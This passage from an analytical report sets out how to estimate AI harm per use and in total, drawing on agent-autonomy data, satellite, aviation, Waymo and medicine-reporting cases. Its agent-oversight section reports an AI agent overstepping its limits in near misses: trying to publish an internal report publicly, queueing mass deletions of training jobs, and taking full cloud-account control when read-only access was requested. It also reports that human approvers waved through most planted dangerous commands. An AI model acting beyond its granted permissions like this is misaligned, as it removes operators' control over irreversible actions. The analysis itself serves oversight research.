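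To bring the loss back to $1,000 by improving the model alone, the developer would need a failure rate of 1 in 300,000 at the original level of use, or 1 in 3 million at ten times that level. Better review could achieve much of this reduction at lower cost. At a million actions, cutting the share of failures that escape review back to 10% would lower the loss from $7,500 to $1,250, while halving the failure rate would lower it only to $3,750. Srivastava and Sah argue that companies generally spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight. The arithmetic supports their argument for a system like this one, but they give no data on what companies spend.

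A more reliable model also does little to reduce the risk from misuse or intended behaviour. Suppose failures add $7,500 a month, misuse $3,000 and intended behaviour $2,000. Halving the failure rate then reduces the $12,500 total by 30%.

### How much autonomy people give agents

The best public data on autonomy come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's programming agent, Claude Code. The data suggest that people give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

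Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had probably stopped approving each step and started watching the agent work. Watching may be good supervision for an error that takes ten minutes to do damage, but it is too slow for a command that deletes a database at once.

The longest runs of uninterrupted work also grew. The 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so a developer that reported only the median would have missed the change in the runs where a mistake can spread furthest. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was growing fast.

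Permissions have kept getting looser. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a permission request, and that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission requests. In August, the company changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans so that the agent no longer asks for approval of each action, and an automated check decides which actions to block.

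Where people do approve actions, their approval may be weak evidence that the actions are safe. Claude Code's users accepted 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would accept 99.99% of requests if 1 command in 10,000 were dangerous. Anthropic tested reviewers more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a programming study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

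The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. But the result is a good reason not to treat every human approval as a working safeguard.

Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies build on the model. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude had access to only part of each customer's system, so it may have missed some safeguards, and some of the actions may have been simulations.

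These shares are fairly reassuring, but the totals can still be large. At 0.8%, a million actions include 8,000 irreversible ones. People were also involved in a smaller share of actions on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and Anthropic expects risky and highly autonomous uses to become more common as agents spread to other fields.

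### Damage through permissions

A well-documented case of the harm broad permissions can do involved conventional trading software, before today's AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The software placed orders without human approval and lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. The loss nearly exhausted the firm's capital, and another company later acquired it.

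The loss averaged almost $10 million a minute. If the loss built up evenly, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited it to about $49 million, even with the same error in the code.

Srivastava and Sah use this case to illustrate their formula. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure does harm, and conclude that the installation had about a 98% chance of failing. A single loss can't establish that probability. A firm that had installed software safely every week for ten years could suffer the same loss, and its failure rate would be about 1 in 500.

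Anthropic describes three cases in which its automated check stopped Claude from doing damage inside the company. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public website. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of software containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

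The company chose to publish these near misses, so they can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. But they illustrate how permissions determine how much harm a mistake does, since an agent that wasn't allowed to delete training jobs could have made the same mistake and caused nothing worse than an error message.

### Doctors who work without AI after using it

Evidence on dependence is harder to find, because researchers have to observe people working without a tool they are used to. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths, and afterwards they used it on some days and not on others.

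The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared the three months before the system was introduced with the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% interval for this 6-percentage-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If AI caused the whole difference, doctors examining 1,000 patients without it would find adenomas in 60 fewer people than before.

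The study doesn't establish that cause. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload may have lowered the detection rate. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

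Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the statistical adjustment missed. The study also has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

Another of the study's results fits the workload explanation. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the 28.4% before the system arrived. A busier schedule could lower both rates, whereas a loss of unaided skill should mainly affect work without AI. However, the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.

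A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, but afterwards it was not clearly different from their starting rate.

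The two studies measured different situations, so they don't contradict each other. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once AI is gone. The Polish situation is closer to a sudden outage, in which people who normally have the tool must manage without it for a day. The evidence for that case is one study with serious confounding. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

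Some loss of unaided skill may also be acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, that doctors may simply move their attention to tasks that AI does less well. They think this becomes unsafe when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs for times when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own study hypothesis-generating.

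### When the system is unavailable

Catherine Menon, a computer scientist whom the Science Media Centre also quotes, warns that health workers who are used to AI may perform worse than they did before they had it if a cyber-attack or computer fault suddenly takes it away. A total based on use, N × p × s, misses this harm because N is zero while the system is down.

An operator therefore has to calculate the harm from outages separately:

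Loss from an outage = hours × tasks per hour × share of tasks that staff cannot do × loss per missed task

Suppose a hospital department normally handles 100 tasks an hour with an AI system, each missed task costs $50, and the system is down for 10 hours. If staff can do 80% of the work by hand, the department misses 200 tasks and loses $10,000. A few years later, after experienced staff have left, the remaining staff can do only 30%, so the same outage costs $35,000. These figures are invented, but they show how greater dependence can raise the loss even when the provider's reliability hasn't changed.

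An outage at a large provider also affects many organisations at once. A hospital that plans to send patients elsewhere may find that nearby hospitals use the same provider and have the same problem.

### How integration can reduce harm

Deeper integration can also make a system safer. An agent with access to a company's records can check a payment against the original order, and software can raise an alarm or restore a backup faster than a person can. The net effect could be to raise or lower risk, so an operator has to measure it.

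Anthropic's experiment supports this reply. Its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, while the testers refused 13.6%. With the check, 11% got through instead of 86%, almost an eightfold reduction. If the check encouraged users to delegate more than eight times as many actions to the agent, with the same share of dangerous ones, the total harm would still rise.

The company's data from real use are favourable but weaker evidence. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged automated sessions three times as often as manual ones, such harm would be slightly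 more common in automated sessions overall.

A safeguard can also change the severity of the failures that remain. In an invented comparison, Srivastava adds an independent spending limit to an agent that fails in 4% of sessions. The share of failures that do harm falls from 80% to 1%, but their average severity rises from 60 to 70 units because the limit misses the larger ones. Expected loss per session still falls from 1.92 to 0.028 units, but a developer that kept using the old severity figure would underestimate the remaining loss.

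The most direct way to measure a safeguard is to plant the same errors with it on and with it off. Small tests can exaggerate the benefit. In another of Srivastava's invented examples, 12 of 40 planted errors do harm without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it, which looks like a 24-fold reduction. A cautious comparison, using the lower bound of the first rate and the upper bound of the second, supports a reduction of only about 2.4-fold.

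Monitoring helps only if somebody can act on its warnings in time. If a monitor detects 90% of failures, staff respond in time to 80% of those, and the response works in 80% of those cases, the operator contains 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%, of failures. Reporting only the 90% detection rate would greatly overstate the protection.

### Indicators of integration and dependence

A developer or operator can report several indicators alongside the number of uses. The first four concern integration and the last two dependence.

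| Indicator | How to measure it | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions without approval | Logs that separate actions approved by a person, checked by software, and not checked | P(harm given failure) |
| Share of planted errors that get through | Known errors inserted during a normal workload | P(harm given failure) |
| Privileges held | A list of what the system can read, change, delete or spend, with limits, and its share of irreversible actions | Severity |
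| Time to detect, stop and recover | Drills and incident records, including the slowest cases | P(harm given failure) and severity |
| Availability of a fallback | Share of normal work that continues when the operator switches the system off | Severity and loss from outages |
| Performance without AI | Regular audits of staff working unaided | Severity and loss from outages |

The share of actions taken without approval is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which tracks the work of programming agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, counts a change as reviewed only if a person other than its author has reviewed it. An agent can accept its own changes, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether a person looked at them. The share of planted errors that get past review shows whether the review works.

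A list describes an agent's privileges more usefully than a single number. Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into those that have no outside effect, reverse automatically, take effort or compensation to reverse, or cannot be reversed. An operator could report how many actions of each kind the agent performs in a month and which of them need a person's approval.

Time spent with a system is a poor indicator of dependence. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but some could presumably do the same work without it, only more slowly. Switching the system off for an afternoon would give better evidence. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors have periods without AI, both to maintain their unaided skills and as part of a wider scheme that audits performance with and without AI separately.

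Averaging the indicators into one score could hide a serious weakness. Srivastava and Sah suggest using the worst of their three measures of automation: who makes the decision, how easily a person can override it, and how quickly anyone detects a failure. An agent that needs approval for every action would still count as highly automated if nobody could detect its errors. R-BED forbids any combined score, which is safer when the indicators measure such different things.

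Customers hold much of this information, so a model's developer may know little beyond its own default settings. The developer can still calculate a range for the expected loss. For the invented agent with 25 failures a month and $500 of loss per harmful failure, if the developer knows only that 10% to 60% of failures escape review, it can report an expected loss of $1,250 to $7,500 a month.

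## Deciding whether the rate or the total should be limited

Whoever decides whether an expected loss of $7,500 a month is acceptable could limit either the risk of each use or the total risk over all uses. A patient wondering whether to ask the medical assistant about a rash needs to know the risk per conversation, which is the same however many other people ask. A health ministry has to deal with everyone who gets dangerous advice, so it also needs to know the total.

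### Individual and societal risk

Risk analysts distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the probability that an activity will kill or seriously injure a particular person. Societal risk is the harm to a whole population, including the chance that one event harms many people.

The two can look very different, as they do for satellites that fall out of orbit. FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to Congress by the US Federal Aviation Administration, forecasts 0.61 casualties a year on the ground by 2035, counting both injuries and deaths. Divided among 8 billion people, that is an individual risk of about 1 in 13 billion a year. Nobody has reason to worry about their own safety, yet debris would hit somebody about every two years. (The FAA describes the forecast as a 61% chance of a casualty.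 If casualties are independent, the chance of at least one is about 46%.)

Individual risk is a reasonable measure for a person deciding whether to go outside, but a poor one for an agency that licenses satellites. Even 800 deaths a year, spread evenly over the world's population, would give each person a yearly risk of only 1 in 10 million. The FAA nevertheless considers individual risk the better measure for space activities because casualties are so rare.

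Analysts draw an F-N curve to show whether people die one at a time or many at once, which neither individual risk nor the expected number of casualties shows. The curve plots the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The FAA's forecast supplies two rough points for the curve if injuries count along with deaths. Accidents with at least one casualty would happen about 0.6 times a year, nearly all of them on the ground. Debris would bring down an aircraft, with an average of 120 people on board, about 0.0007 times a year, or once in 1,400 years. Aircraft accidents would be almost 900 times rarer than ground accidents, but would account for a seventh as many expected casualties a year.

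Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) that the whole curve matters because expected losses are not enough for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extra weight to the extremes. A regulator can build that aversion into a limit by requiring the curve to stay below a line. One line might allow accidents that kill ten times as many people to happen a tenth as often. A stricter line would allow them only a hundredth as often.

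As use grows, an F-N curve moves up if failures are independent, because doubling the use doubles the frequency of accidents of every size. If failures come from a shared flaw, the frequency barely changes but each accident has more victims, so the curve moves to the right, which is worse under a strict line.

### A limit on each satellite

Since 2001, US government guidelines have required the risk of a casualty to be below 1 in 10,000 for each object that re-enters the atmosphere. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US commercial satellites, applies the same limit to each spacecraft. This is a limit on the rate, so the total it permits depends on how many satellites come down. If every satellite were exactly at the limit, the expected number of casualties per year would be about 0.01 with 98 re-entries and 0.98 with 9,800.

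The larger number, 0.61 expected casualties, is the FAA's forecast for 2035. It assumes that companies complete all 12 large constellations they had proposed by March 2021, with about 55,000 satellites in orbit. That is about 1 expected casualty per 16,000 satellites, so the average satellite would comfortably meet the limit even though the total would be more than eight times its 2021 level of 0.072. The FAA notes that a satellite in SpaceX's Starlink network would easily meet the limit, but that thousands of them could still pose a significant risk over time.

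SpaceX disputes the forecast for its Starlink satellites, which account for over 85% of the forecast risk. The company says its satellites burn up completely and pose no risk to anyone on the ground. The Aerospace Corporation, the research group that did the FAA's analysis, assumed that three dangerous pieces of each satellite would survive. *SpaceX fires back at FAA report* (Wattles, 2023) describes SpaceX's request for a correction. The Aerospace Corporation replied that it was in contact with SpaceX to "review and update the data", according to the broadcaster KTVZ.

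If SpaceX is right, the 2035 total falls to about 0.09 casualties a year, close to the 2021 level. The dispute is about the risk per satellite and doesn't weaken the case for multiplying that risk by the number of satellites. If anything, it shows why the total is worth calculating, because three fragments per satellite make no difference to whether one Starlink satellite passes the limit but determine whether the whole network contributes almost none of the world's risk or most of it.

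A limit on the total would be harder to run. When the FCC asked for comments, companies with large constellations preferred to have each spacecraft assessed separately, and others preferred a cumulative assessment. The FAA lists some practical problems, such as whether to give a fixed annual allowance to whoever applies first or divide it equally among the year's applicants, and whether to count a satellite in the year it goes up or the year it comes down. The FAA also has no authority over launches by foreign companies from other countries, so it might see only half of a constellation.

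A regulator of AI would face much the same problems. If it capped the failures of each product, a company could split one product into two to double the number it was allowed. If it capped the failures of all medical chatbots together, it would have to divide the total among developers, and a new developer with a safer model might find none left.

The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recommends a compromise in which operators keep each spacecraft's risk below 1 in 10,000 and also evaluate the risk of the whole system every year. Operators then know the total without having to divide up an allowance. But the coalition doesn't say what should happen if the total is too high.

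### How aviation derived a rate from a total

Aircraft designers work to a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for each way in which an aircraft's systems can fail. The helicopter magazine Vertical and the International Federation of Airworthiness give the reasoning behind it:

1. In the 1970s, there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, from all causes.
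2. About 10% of these involved the aircraft's systems, which makes four per 10 million hours.
3. To improve on that record, the target for all systems together became less than one per 10 million hours.
4. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each could have only a hundredth of the target, or one per billion hours.

According to MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, the original intention was that each system failure should have less than a 1-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe over 10 million flight hours, which gives the same figure.

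The fourth step is the most useful for AI. A developer that sets a separate limit for each kind of failure can meet every limit and still have an unacceptable total, because the total also depends on how many kinds there are. Aviation avoided this by setting a target for the total and dividing it among an assumed 100 failure conditions. But this guarantees that the target is met only if there are no more than 100. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, its systems would cause one accident per million hours, ten times the target.

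The limit doesn't depend on how much a fleet flies. If each of 100 failure conditions caused exactly one accident per billion flight hours, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would average one accident a year, and a fleet that flew 100 million would average ten.

Air traffic growth became a concern in the 1990s because the US airlines' fatal accident rate had stopped falling and the industry expected flying to double in 15 to 20 years. According to the safety magazine ISHN, the industry worried that twice as many accidents would alarm the public even if flying was no more dangerous than before. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, cites a forecast that commercial aviation accidents could rise to nine a year by 2007.

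Two airline crashes in 1996 killed a total of 340 people. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) and a second commission set up by Congress both called for an 80% cut in the accident rate within ten years. Both commissions were worried about the total but set a target for the rate. Every airline could work towards a lower rate without anyone having to divide an allowance between them and decide how much each could fly.

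The industry came fairly close to the target. Arkansas Online (2007) reports that the fatal accident rate fell by about 65%, from one in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million. Those rates imply a fall of about 56%, so the newspaper may have used a different starting point for its percentage.

Either fall in the accident rate would have been enough to reduce the total. A forecast of doubling in 15 to 20 years implies growth to about 1.5 times the original level in ten years. With that growth, an 80% cut in the rate leaves 30% of the original number of accidents, a 65% cut leaves about half, and a 56% cut leaves about two-thirds. By the break-even rule, a cut of less than a third would have let the total rise. An AI developer can use the same method by choosing an acceptable total, forecasting use, and working out the failure rate it needs, but it would have to do this far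 more often than once a decade.

### The objection that benefits also grow

The strongest argument against limiting totals is that benefits also grow with use. A widely used system may cause more harm than a rarely used one just because more people find it useful, and it may replace something worse.

In an invented example, assistant A handles 100 million medical conversations a month with 1 failure per million, and assistant B handles 10 million with 5 per million. Together they produce 150 failures a month. A regulator limits each product to 80 failures a month, so A has to turn away 20 million conversations, and those people go to B. A now has 80 failures and B has 150, which is over the limit. The limit has raised the total from 150 to 230 by pushing people towards the more dangerous product.

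Driverless taxis are the best real test of this objection, because one company, Waymo, publishes both its crashes and its miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo estimates that average human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77. Waymo's rates and percentages give the following totals.

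| Type of crash | Waymo's cars | Average human drivers, same distance | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 841 |
| Airbag deployment | 80 | 437 | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 55 |

Both the harm and the benefit have grown with distance. Three months earlier, at just over 220 million miles, the company's cars had avoided 707 injury crashes (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). The reduction was 82% at both dates, so Waymo's own injury crashes rose from about 155 to 182 while the number avoided rose by 134. Someone who saw only the rise in Waymo's own crashes might want fewer driverless taxis, but on these figures that would lead to more injuries.

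Waymo recommends comparing rates because a growing fleet has more crashes even as it gets safer. It also argues that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised total miles driven by over 80%. That figure is too low. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.77, so Waymo's cars could drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

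### Disputes over the human baseline

Waymo's 182 crashes are close to a direct count, but the 841 avoided crashes are an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without Waymo.

One uncertainty is how many of human drivers' crashes go unreported. US government researchers estimate that drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards. If it did this by dividing by 0.68, removing the adjustment would lower the human rate to about 2.6 per million miles and the number of crashes avoided to about 510. The figure of 510 is probably too low, since Waymo has to report even minor injuries that a human driver might not.

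In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, read descriptions of driverless cars' crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Reassuringly, this independent team used a different method and got almost the same percentage as the company.

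Results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that police-reportable crashes of all kinds were 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. The San Francisco figure includes minor crashes and covers an earlier period than Waymo's, so the two don't contradict each other. Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, so the San Francisco Bay Area supplies about 59% of the crashes avoided from 30% of the miles. An error in the San Francisco benchmark would therefore affect the net total more than an error in any other city's.

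People also disagree about which human drivers to compare autonomous vehicles with. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, by the New York campaign group Open Plans, argues that the fair comparison is with professional taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who it says are safer than everyday drivers. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, covered the group's finding that Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire fleet. The researchers have since retracted that safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, but the comparison is still worth making because a passenger who takes a driverless taxi might otherwise have taken one with a driver. Waymo says that no public data allow a comparison with taxi drivers across a wide range of crashes.

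The calculation also assumes that each of Waymo's miles replaces one that a person would have driven. Some do not, such as miles on trips that passengers would otherwise have made by bus, and Open Plans expects robotaxis to add to the miles driven in New York. If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, the number of injury crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 330, or to about 166 without the adjustment for unreported crashes. All three estimates show a reduction in injury crashes, but the largest is about five times the smallest.

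None of this shows whether the cars reduce deaths. At the average US death rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in only about three deaths, too few for a useful comparison. *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, in The New Republic, quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who thinks it will take a billion miles to find out. He adds that most of the data come from places with good driving conditions.

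Outsiders cannot make even these rough calculations for other robotaxi companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that US rules require the companies to report crashes but not miles, so the public has a crash total but no crash rate. The IIHS wants the regulator to require companies to report both crashes and miles.

AI assistants are harder to assess than cars because the alternative to using them has rarely been measured. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain might otherwise have phoned a doctor, searched the web or done nothing, and the chatbot's net effect depends heavily on which of these they would have done. If the chatbot sends 1,000 people to hospital in time, only those who wouldn't have gone anyway should count as a benefit.

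### What a net total leaves out

The objection shows that a gross total is a bad basis for deciding whether to allow a system, but the gross total is still needed for other decisions. A city can use the net total to decide whether to admit driverless taxis, and the gross total to estimate how many injured people will need ambulances and compensation. The company can use the gross total to find what to fix. Waymo classes 88 of its injury crashes, about half, as front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. These were only 48% below the human benchmark, while collisions at intersections were 96% below it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40% less often, so most of these crashes probably involved another driver running into the back of a Waymo. A company that looked only at the 841 crashes avoided could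 miss this.

The people harmed may also be different from those who benefit. Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with a benchmark of about 93. Pedestrians as a group are much safer, but those injured in the seven crashes had not chosen to ride in a driverless car and did not benefit from the crashes that were avoided.

A system with a net benefit sometimes leaves a whole group worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical assistant causes 50 serious errors a month and prevents 200, for a net benefit of 150. Speakers of a language it handles badly suffer 30 of the errors, and it prevents only 5 for them. They are worse off by 25 a month, while everyone else is better off by 175. The figure of 150 doesn't show this, so a net total should come with separate figures for any group that might be worse off.

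Offsetting works least well for catastrophes, because whether the benefits exceed the harms can depend on the probability of disaster, which is the number the developer knows least about. An AI system might prevent 1,000 deaths a year but have a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. The expected loss from the disaster is 100 deaths a year, so the system appears to save 900 lives a year. The developer can measure the 1,000 from records, but the 1 in 100,000 is a judgement about something that has never happened. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year and the system does far more harm than good.

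A defender of expected value could reply that refusing the system would also lead to deaths, about 900 a year if the estimate is right. That is a serious loss under any rule. However, a society can recover from a bad year of ordinary accidents much more easily than from 10 million deaths at once, and saving lives this year doesn't make the disaster less likely. The case for accepting the risk would be much stronger if the developer could get most of the benefit while avoiding the disaster, such as by giving the system less access. The developer should look for such an option before subtracting expected deaths from lives saved.

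### Which figure to report

A person deciding whether to use a system usually needs only the rate, provided it applies to people like them. The rate is also the right figure for comparing two products or checking whether a new version has improved.

A developer should add the gross total whenever someone else, such as a regulator, a hospital or an insurer, has to deal with the consequences. It should also do so when it has no credible estimate of what people would do without the system, because a gross total doesn't require one.

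Decisions about whether to permit, expand or withdraw a system that replaces something else should take the net total into account. That total is trustworthy only if the developer names the alternative and the share of use that replaces it, and shows how much the total changes under other reasonable assumptions. A decision about expansion should use the net effect of the additional use, which may differ from the effect of existing use. For example, Waymo's record in Phoenix is weak evidence about how its cars would perform in a city with heavy snow.

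A regulator deciding on a widely used system needs all three. For ordinary harms, it would generally do better to limit the rate, and tighten that limit as use grows, than to cap the number of uses. The aviation commissions tightened their rate limits in this way. A cap can push people towards a worse alternative, as it did with assistants A and B.

For catastrophic harms, the limit should apply to the total probability over a period, and benefits elsewhere should not offset the risk. If a government tolerated a 1-in-10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year and divided this equally among ten developers, each developer's limit would be 1 in 100,000 a year. Testing cannot confirm that a system with 10 billion independent uses a year meets even a 1% annual limit, so the developer would have to show that most uses cannot cause a catastrophe, for example because the system has no access to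 anything that could cause one.

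## Writing the statement and keeping it current

Whether the limit applies to the rate or the total, the developer has to write its estimate down so that other people can check it and can tell when it is out of date. A complete statement has eight parts:

1. The harm it covers and the period, such as a month or a year.
2. The version of the system and its safeguards.
3. The assumed scale, who has access, and what the system may do without approval.
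4. The failure rate, with its uncertainty and the evidence for it.
5. The total at today's scale and at two or three larger ones.
6. Whether one cause could produce many failures at once.
7. The harms and uses that the estimate leaves out.
8. The review triggers, meaning the changes in use, access or evidence that require a new estimate.

The statement defines the harm first because every later number depends on that definition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest also adds gibberish. A developer that switched from the broadest definition to the narrowest could report a lower failure rate without changing its model.

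For the second part, the developer should take credit only for safeguards it has tested. In R-BED, Srivastava requires an upper bound on the residual risk or an explicit refusal to estimate it, so that nobody mistakes a missing number for zero.

### A complete statement and a misleading one

Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent for online shops. All the figures are invented. The company could announce its new version like this:

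> Version 4 of our agent makes 60% fewer costly errors per conversation than version 3.

A complete statement about the same agent would be:

> This statement covers money that customers lose in a month because the agent charges, refunds or cancels the wrong order and nobody corrects the error within a day. It applies to version 4 with its payment checks switched on. The agent handles 3 million conversations a month with shoppers in the EU and can move up to €200 without a person's approval. We compared 200,000 randomly chosen conversations with payment records and found 20 errors, or 100 per million (95% interval: 61 to 154), with an average loss of €50. At the current level of use, we expect 300 errors a month (180 to 460), costing customers €15,000. If only the number of conversations changes, we expect 600 errors (370 to 930) and €30,000 at 6 million a month, and 1,500 errors (920 to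 2,320) and €75,000 at 15 million. Version 3 made about 250 errors a month in 1 million conversations. Most of these errors are unrelated, but a single fault in the model or a price list could cause wrong charges in 5% of conversations for the six hours we would need to stop it. That would affect about 1,250 customers today and 6,250 at 15 million conversations a month. We put the chance of such a fault at 2% a year, based on judgement rather than measurement. The monthly totals exclude such faults, leaks of personal data, fraud, losses while the agent is unavailable, and use through two resellers who do not report their traffic to us. We will redo this estimate after six months, or sooner if use passes 4.3 million conversations in 30 days, a monthly check of 50,000 conversations finds 10 or more errors, or a fault affects many customers. We will also redo it before we change the model, the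 agent's tools or the €200 limit.

The announcement is true, since the rate fell from 250 to 100 per million. But use tripled, so by the break-even rule a 60% cut was not quite enough to keep the total from rising, and the expected number of errors rose from 250 to 300 a month. The rise is uncertain because the interval of 180 to 460 includes 250, but the audit rules out a fall in the total close to 60%.

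The intervals cover only the sampling error in the failure rate, not a change in the average loss or the arrival of customers with different problems.

The shared fault has its own paragraph in the statement because it would cost customers about €62,500 in six hours but, at a 2% chance a year, adds only about €100 to the expected monthly loss.

The trigger is set at 10 errors in a monthly check to allow for chance variation. At the current rate, 50,000 conversations contain 5 errors on average, and 10 or more would turn up in only about 3% of months. If the rate doubled, 10 or more would turn up in about 54% of months, so the company would probably notice within two or three months. It would notice sooner with a larger check.

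### Safety reports for medicines

Companies that sell medicines already have to report risk together with exposure. The format comes from *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)*, an international standard that the European Medicines Agency publishes. Each report estimates how many patients have taken the medicine since the last report and, where possible, since its first approval anywhere in the world.

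The company must describe how it made the estimate and the method's limitations. If it can't estimate the number of patients, it may report days of treatment or prescriptions. It may use sales figures, such as tonnes or doses sold, only when it has nothing better. An AI developer could similarly count the opportunities for each harm where it can, conversations where it can't, and tokens sold only as a last resort.

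Under the guideline, companies should also use the same method in every report. A company that changes its method must give both calculations in the report that introduces the change. The same rule would help with AI. The invented general-purpose chatbot's risk halved per message but rose by half per user, so a developer that switched units would have to show both results.

Companies should normally break exposure down by age, sex, dose, region and the condition treated. They also report what they know about unapproved use and about use in children, pregnant women and people with liver or kidney disease. For each important risk, the report gives the number of cases, the extent of use and how precise both figures are. The size of the treated population helps determine whether a risk counts as important.

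In many regions, companies report on a new medicine every six months for at least the first two years. Reports may then become less frequent, but can become more frequent again when regulators approve a new use or a new group of patients. An AI service that starts serving children or hospitals would similarly need a new review, even if it had a long record with other users.

Two differences limit the comparison. The exposure estimates describe past use, so an AI statement has to also give the totals at larger scales. And AI use can grow much faster than a reporting cycle allows for. A company has 70 days after its data cut-off to submit a six-month or annual report, and a service that grows 10% a month becomes about a quarter larger in that time.

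### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to models with systemic risk. The chapter calls for much of the information in a complete statement, but never for total risk as a function of use.

| Measure | What providers must do | What it leaves open |
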